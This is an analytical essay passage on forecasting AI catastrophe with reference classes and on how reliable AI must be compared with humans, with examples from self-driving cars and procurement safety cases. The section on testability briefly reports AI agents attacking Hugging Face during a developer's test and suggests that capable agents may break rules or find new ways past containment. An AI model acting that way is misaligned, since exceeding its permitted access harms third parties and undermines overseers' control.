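The species class depends mostly on what one species did to others. But humans are also the only known minds that can take on nearly any task, and some people use them to predict how an AI would think and behave. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) predicts future machine-learning systems using several loose reference classes, which he calls *anchors*. Using the human anchor, he expected AI systems to eventually master tools, learn efficiently and plan over months, since people could do these things and the systems of the time could not. AI agents now use tools routinely and can complete some tasks that take people many hours. Humans have therefore been a fairly good guide to AI's capabilities, though this doesn't show that they are a good guide to its goals.

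In the discussion of *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, one commenter argues that AGI would by definition think, which puts it in a class with "humans and nearly nothing else". The reply is that this class has "a single data point", whereas complex systems such as economies and ecosystems provide many more. Steinhardt almost certainly wrote this reply, since it promises another post that Thursday. He makes the same point in *Anchor Weights for ML*, where he gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3, which is about 3% of the total.

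Another commenter finds it hard to assign such weights without a specific question, because future systems will resemble humans in some ways and not in others. This seems right, since it would be reasonable to give humans a lot of weight when predicting which office jobs an AI could learn, but much less when predicting whether it would mind being switched off.

One case is a very weak basis for a frequency. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next kind of general intelligence will be dangerous is 1 in 3 if humans count as one safe case, and 2 in 3 if they count as one dangerous case because of the megafauna extinctions. Counting each person separately would give a much bigger sample, but people share nearly all their genes, so their good behaviour may have common causes that an AI lacks.

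Quintin Pope and Alex Turner take almost the opposite view in "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment", which the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) released as audio. They want researchers to have evidence that a line of research is promising before pursuing it. They doubt there is strong evidence that working out how to build an AI that maximises the number of diamonds in the world would be productive, though it may sound like an easier version of the alignment problem. By contrast, people do come to care about other people and sometimes about animals. Some process must produce this, so the question of how it works is guaranteed to have an answer.

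Both sides can be right, because they want to know different things. One aeroplane that has never crashed is poor evidence about how often aeroplanes crash, but an engineer can learn a great deal by taking it apart. Pope and Turner's approach could therefore help someone build a safe AI without estimating how likely the next AI is to be safe.

How much of human kindness an engineer could copy depends on where it comes from. In the discussion of Steinhardt's post, one commenter argues that guilt, revenge and a sense of fairness come from innate reactions that evolved in small groups. An AI would not need these reactions to invent a better solar cell. People also differ enormously in their social drives, and sociopaths can be as competent as other people. The other commenter thinks that most of these feelings are learned, starting from a few simple drives such as empathy. Though more optimistic,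 this commenter also says that developers would want an AI to have some equivalent of empathy, so on either account intelligence alone would not make an AI kind.

Treating humans as a success is also somewhat circular. People infer human values largely from how most humans behave, so it is no surprise that most humans live up to them. To show that a learning process reliably produces the values its designer wants, one would need a case where the designer chose those values beforehand.

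It is also unclear whether the data point is a person or a society. *Alignment is social* describes the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others. If people behave well largely because of the norms and institutions around them, which is also the concern of Voudouris and colleagues, then studying how one human mind works would miss much of what makes them behave well.

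### The dispute over the outside view

A forecaster who takes the *inside view* of a project predicts its outcome from the project's own details, while one who takes the *outside view* starts from how similar projects turned out. Freitas-Groff quotes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that, when both are applied with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". People who take the inside view tend to underestimate costs and delays. Freitas-Groff also cites research by Philip Tetlock, which found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

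In 2004 the planners of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost £320 million. Consultants took an outside view, comparing it with past projects, and estimated an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million. The line opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The consultants' estimate was closer than the planners', but still much too low.

The consultants could compare the tram project with records of finished projects. No such records exist for AGI, and most of Freitas-Groff's classes are closer to analogies than to base rates. Evidence that the outside view works for trams therefore gives only modest support for using what happened to mammoths to forecast what AI will do.

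Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of an AI catastrophe, criticised one use of reference classes in "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter". As Freitas-Groff describes the problem, people say that reference classes work even when they feel wrong, and can then dismiss any objection as one of those feelings. Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should start a conversation rather than end it. People can start with how often the outcome occurred in the class, then ask how much other arguments should change that estimate.

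Suppose an argument about how developers train AI systems raises the estimated odds of a catastrophe tenfold. A prior of 0.34% would rise to about 3.3%, and a prior of 3.3% to about 25%. The estimate still depends heavily on the prior, but it now depends on the argument too. Someone who gave the species class extra weight because AI systems may pursue goals can't use those goals again as a reason to raise the estimate, because that would count the same fact twice.

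A second complaint is that each side picks the reference class that suits it, which people call *reference-class tennis*. For example, one person who no longer expected an AI catastrophe suggested classing it with "things I used to believe", such as Christianity and Marxism, and giving it a probability of 1 in 100,000. But someone dropping a belief is very weak evidence about AI, since they may have dropped it because one argument failed while others remained sound.

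Freitas-Groff admits that his study leaves a lot of room for this game. He answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person needs for a high or low estimate. That is a fair defence of making the list, but it gives no way to choose from it. If Hájek is right that every probability depends on what one takes as given, there is no single correct probability to find. People can still argue about which similarities matter, and would have to even if they never mentioned a reference class.

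### Whether "AI is different" can be tested

People who expect a catastrophe often reject reference classes in which catastrophes are rare, on the grounds that AI is different. Critics reply that this makes the claim untestable. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so no sample can include it. Its proponents can dismiss any obstacle, such as the need for factories or human helpers, by assuming that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. Since nobody has specified the system, they can also suppose that it differs from past cases in whatever way would support their conclusion. They can discount good behaviour by today's AI because they expect the dangerous kind to come later.

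This is a good objection to some arguments. "A sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way" is hard to refute, because any AI that fails can be called not intelligent enough. But people can also name a difference and say what it should lead to, and then test whether they were right. Steinhardt treats the idea that AI systems are perfect optimisers as one of his anchors, and says anyone using it would have correctly predicted that language models would imitate human falsehoods, because training rewards them for likely text rather than true text. He also thinks it was a mistake in early thought experiments to assume one AI system far more powerful than any other technology of its time.

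The prediction that capable agents would break rules to reach a goal could also have failed. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for it. Many years of companies running ever more capable agents without a similar incident would have been evidence against it. Either observation provides little direct evidence about extinction, but so do the historical frequencies that critics prefer.

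The claim that a new case is different is also sometimes correct. An observer 100,000 years ago who judged humans by the long record of earlier species, in which new species hardly ever wiped out many others, would have been badly wrong. In 1944, statistics on ordinary explosives would have been a poor guide to what a single atomic bomb could do to a city a year later. In both cases the useful question was what had changed. Most new species and weapons are not exceptions, so anyone who claims that one is should have to describe the difference before the result is known.

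Critics also argue that predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable than explanations of the past, which scholars still dispute despite extensive records. For example, they disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet has added to the economy. Predictions about AI probably are less reliable, but that is a reason for uncertainty rather than for a low probability of catastrophe, and it counts equally against confident predictions that AI will turn out fine.

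### AI as a normal technology

The main alternative to treating AI as an exception is to treat it as a normal technology. On this view, AI will spread over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, because companies need time to reorganise their work and people will still decide where to use it. Faults will be found as it spreads, and there will be time to fix them.

The history of technology is probably the best available guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but it is a much worse guide to whether AI will eventually do all the mental work that people do. Television and telephones never did, but nobody could have explained how they might. The mechanism is much clearer for AI, which already does some of this work.

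Normal technologies have sometimes changed the world drastically too. Freitas-Groff estimates a 1.3% chance that a historic invention transforms the world within fifty years, on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution, and an 18% chance for inventions that seemed potentially transformative beforehand. Someone who puts AI among the latter can consider it a normal technology and still expect a fair chance of upheaval.

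How fast AI spreads may matter less for a catastrophe than for jobs. AI can't cause mass unemployment until many employers have adopted it, but one system may be enough to cause an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test run by their own developer, so slow adoption by other companies would not have prevented the attack. People who see AI as a normal technology can reply that one system can do only limited damage until somebody connects it to power stations, banks or weapons, which people can decide not to do.

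This reply depends on an AI system having only the access that people choose to give it. Computer worms may be the closest precedent among ordinary technologies. They have spread to many machines without the owners' permission, and people have usually contained them. But a capable AI agent, unlike a traditional worm, might invent a new way in when someone blocks the old one.

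## Whether AI should be held to a higher standard than humans

Before people connect an AI system to a power station or a pharmacy, they have to decide how reliable it must be. A standard of *parity* requires the system to be no worse than the humans it replaces. A *margin* requires it to be better than them by a stated amount. Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard works as a margin, because such a driver is better than average. An *absolute limit* caps the harm the system may cause, regardless of how well humans do the job.

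An AI can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the invented cases below, the margin allows the AI at most a quarter of the human failure rate, and the absolute limit is 1 failure in 1,000 tasks.

| Task | Human failures per 1,000 | AI failures per 1,000 | Parity | Margin | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing up doctors' notes | 10 | 8 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Checking invoices | 10 | 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
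| Dispensing medicine | 0.4 | 0.8 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The absolute limit excludes a system that makes a fifth as many errors as people do and allows one that makes twice as many.

### The cost of refusing a slightly better machine

The main argument for parity is that if a machine is slightly better than people at a dangerous job, refusing to use it means more people die. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 scenarios for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In the first, consumers can buy cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they cover 80% of the miles that Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators hold the cars back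 until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives. Kalra and Groves found no scenario in which waiting saved more lives in the long run.

Very little of the benefit comes from the cars being 10% safer at first. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if cars that were 10% safer covered a tenth of the miles, they would save about 370 lives a year. Most of the 1.1 million lives depend on the cars becoming 90% safer, and on the assumption that this happens sooner if many people use them. Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt that mass adoption is necessary. Its cars achieved their 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo did need public roads, though, so a rule that kept all imperfect cars off them could still lead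 to many deaths.

The average driver may also be the wrong comparison, because matching the people an AI replaces can be a stricter standard than matching the average person. In the Swiss Re study, drivers of the latest cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. If they switched to self-driving cars that were only 10% safer than the average driver, their injury claims would go up by about an eighth.

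Kalra thinks the right policy probably lies between the two scenarios, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a company that develops self-driving vehicles, and says this had no influence on the report. Bonnefon, in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, points out that cars only slightly safer than the average driver would still have many accidents, and that the media would cover them. If every car in America were 10% safer, about 33,000 people a year would still die in crashes.

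### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that the worry about a backlash is reasonable. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked half of a sample of 1,745 Americans how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving taxi that was 10% safer than the average driver. MacTech (2018) reports a study in *Risk Analysis* that used a different method and found that people would accept self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% less risk. Waymo's cars already meet this standard for injury crashes, but have not yet been shown to meet it for deaths.

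Part of the explanation is that people overrate their own driving. On average, respondents thought that 63% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, but drivers as a group can't be safer than their own average. In a second survey, half of the respondents thought they were safer than at least 76% of drivers. Someone with half the average accident rate is sensible to refuse a car that is only 10% safer than average, because it would raise her risk by 80%. But many people who would refuse for this reason are wrong about how well they drive.

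Shariff and colleagues then tried to correct this overconfidence in a third study of 1,925 people by telling half of them that most people overrate themselves. Those participants put themselves at about the 61st percentile for safety, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human taxi drivers, but the researchers found no clear change in what they demanded of machines. Overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to be why people demand so much of machines.

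On average, participants in this study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. So people are strict with human drivers too, and only the 11-point difference is a double standard. People may apply it because they particularly resent harm from something that was supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Unlike overconfidence, this preference isn't plainly a mistake, since people may reasonably care about how harm comes about as well as how often.

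All of these answers are about hypothetical cars. The third study took place in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Shariff and colleagues note that passengers often become comfortable soon after they get into a self-driving car, and may then trust it too much. What people would choose to ride in also doesn't settle what a government should allow, because pedestrians have no say in which cars drive past them.

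### The double-standard debate

Philosophers have discussed double standards for machines mainly in connection with transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) agree that people should have some right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. But they think some proposals go too far by requiring access to the algorithm's inner workings, because nobody gets that kind of access to the mind of a judge or a loan officer. A loan officer may turn down an applicant for looking scruffy, without realising that this was the reason, and then sincerely give a more respectable one. Human explanations are still useful, because a few sentences about the main reason are enough for most purposes, and a long technical account can make a decision harder to understand. Zerilli and colleagues would like algorithms to give the same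 kind of explanation, in terms of something like beliefs and desires.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that in some situations algorithms should be more transparent than people. If a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, explaining its behavior in terms of beliefs and desires doesn't help, and engineers have to know how it works inside. They also mention, without developing the point, that humans, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

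Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics of algorithms overestimate people, and the survey of drivers shows that people overestimate human reliability as well. That is a good reason to measure how well humans do before setting a standard for machines. Zerilli and colleagues' point about excessive detail doesn't apply to reliability, because an explanation can be too long to be useful, but a lower failure rate is never a drawback in itself. The only reason to object to demanding one is the expense and harm involved in achieving it, including the lives lost while everyone waits.

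The reasons for holding AI to a higher standard mostly support demanding more evidence from machines, rather than fewer errors. Engineers examining a broken machine need records and access, especially if every copy has the same fault. Because machines have no privacy to protect, their owners can test and monitor them more closely than staff, although Hardoon would like staff monitored too. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes researchers who think it may be harmful to demand more transparency of "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" than of people. It replies that someone first has to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

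An AI system that must prove it is as reliable as people may have to outperform them in testing. Suppose people fail at 1% of some task, and a hospital tests an AI system on 10,000 cases. If the system fails 90 times, its measured failure rate is 0.9%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.07%. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than people, it can fail at most 83 times, which is 17% below the 100 failures expected at the human rate. With a million test cases, the required margin would be less than 2%. A margin required only because evidence is limited should therefore shrink as the evidence grows.

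### Dependence on AI

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that we should demand more reliability from AI than any past technology has achieved, because we will rely on AI more. Useful technologies are hard to give up once people depend on them, and they can then fail suddenly. The post's examples are the Irish potato crop, Dutch dams and banks.

AI systems also come to rely on one another. In another of the post's examples, a chatbot consults a search engine and finds a page whose author used an AI summary of a report on a Covid model whose code programmers had written with an AI assistant. If an answer depends on ten such steps, each independent and 99% reliable, all ten will be right about 90% of the time. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each step has to be about 99.9% reliable. An AI system that is as reliable as people at each step can still be less reliable overall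 if it needs more steps.

The post doesn't say how much reliability would be enough, and its author admits to guessing. It adds that even a perfect record would be insufficient, because AI will face situations nobody has observed. Such a standard is very hard to check. Showing that a system has ten nines of reliability, the figure that follows from Vance's assumptions about drivers, would take about 30 billion independent trials without a failure.

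People can also reduce their dependence. The potato blight was so deadly because many Irish people ate little else. A commenter on the post describes the *core catcher*, a specially shaped floor under a nuclear reactor that separates the molten fuel if every other defence fails. The commenter suggests assuming that attempts to contain AI will sometimes fail too, and preparing a simple fallback. Another commenter notes that search engines are extremely unreliable but still useful, presumably because people can ignore a bad result. The demand for unprecedented reliability is most convincing where nobody would notice a failure in time or have anything to fall back on.

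### Fewer errors per task, more errors in total

Heavier use can increase harm even if people don't come to depend on AI. Suppose human advisers give 100,000 consultations a year and get 1% of them wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. An AI system gets only 0.5% wrong, but it is so cheap that people consult it a million times, and it makes 5,000 errors. In general:

change in total errors = (AI error rate / human error rate) × (AI use / human use)

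If an AI's error rate is half the human rate but it handles ten times as many cases, it makes five times as many errors in total (0.5 × 10 = 5). To keep the total from rising, the AI would need a tenth of the human error rate. A limit on total errors therefore requires the AI to beat humans by a wider margin as its use grows.

The extra 900,000 consultations can also do some good. If those people would otherwise have guessed, and guessed wrong a fifth of the time, they would have made 180,000 errors that nobody counted. Including those errors, the total would fall from 181,000 to 5,000. The extra use helps when it replaces a guess, but some of it may replace something better, such as a visit to a doctor. Judging its effect therefore requires knowing what people would have done without it.

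The reply is weaker if the errors harm people who don't benefit. If robotaxis had half the crash rate of human drivers but were so cheap that traffic grew tenfold, passengers would get many more trips, but pedestrians would face five times as many crashes. The reply fails completely for extinction. If each use of an AI system carried half the extinction risk of a human doing the same job, ten times the use would make extinction about five times as likely, as long as the risk was small, and no number of useful consultations would make up for that.

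### Parity in a safety case

Lee and colleagues show how an organisation might argue for parity, using a case from government purchasing. Two reviewers normally score each bid for a contract independently. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them, using the bid and the scoring rules. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the safety case measures how inconsistent the two reviewers are with each other. The inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. The limit was 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer.

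The evidence for this is thin because the trial used only 200 synthetic bids. If the percentages are shares of those bids, the difference is less than half a bid. If the two sets of reviews are treated as independent, the human-AI pair could plausibly be up to 2.6 points worse than the human pair, which would nearly double the inconsistency. At the same rates, showing that the human-AI pair is no more than 1 point worse would take more than 1,000 bids.

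The 5% limit is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on the difference between the two pairs, which would allow the human-AI pair a rate of 8%, almost three times the human rate. They then compare the 5% with the human-AI pair's own rate of 2.8%, as if it were an absolute limit. The pilot passes under either definition.

Consistency between reviewers is a poor measure of accuracy. If the human reviewer copied the AI's scores, the inconsistency would fall to zero, but the second review would be worthless. The two might also agree because they share a weakness, such as a liking for polished prose. The safety case uses a pair of human reviewers as its baseline because procurement policy already accepts that arrangement. That is a practical reason, but it doesn't show that two humans usually pick the best bid.

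### When each model is the baseline for the next

Developers update AI systems often and can easily compare each new version with the last one instead of with people. Lee and colleagues suggest showing that an update is not significantly worse than the previous version or an alternative system. But a small test could easily miss a failure rate 5% higher than the previous version's. If every update raised the rate by that much, all of them could pass, and after 20 updates the failure rate would be about 2.7 times the original.

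Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn of a similar problem with dangerous capabilities. A developer can argue that a new model adds little to the risk from models already available. Raman and colleagues say that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk" as more come out. They are most concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't effectively withdraw.

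A fixed baseline avoids this. Studies of whether a model helps people make weapons, for example, often compare it with an internet search. A government could compare every version of its AI reviewer with the original pair of humans. It should keep the original results, because human performance can change too. If officials lose practice at scoring bids, the AI will compare better with them even if it hasn't improved.

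Raman and colleagues also want margins of safety, and they hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. For weapons, an AI that matches human experts is already dangerous. When Raman and colleagues wrote, one of Anthropic's red lines was human-level expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recommend setting the limit well below that, perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert, especially for open-weight models.

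### Jobs that no human does

An AI system might check every payment in a country for fraud within a second, which no group of people could do. It would replace nobody, so there would be no human failure rate to compare it with. One could instead compare having the system with not having it, weighing the fraud it prevented against the new harm of blocking legitimate payments by mistake.

An absolute limit still makes sense here, but it requires estimating the risk without a record of failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, in which engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster and estimate how likely each one is. For an electricity network, they can combine the failure rates of generators, transformers and other parts. Modern AI systems don't divide as neatly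 into parts, and they may fail in ways that nobody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for estimates in broad bands, such as factors of ten, instead of exact probabilities.

If assessors can only place the risk in a broad band, they may not be able to tell whether a system meets the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster per year, and assessors can say only that the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Raman and colleagues recommend erring on the side of safety when the evidence is uncertain, which here would mean keeping the system switched off until someone can narrow the estimate.
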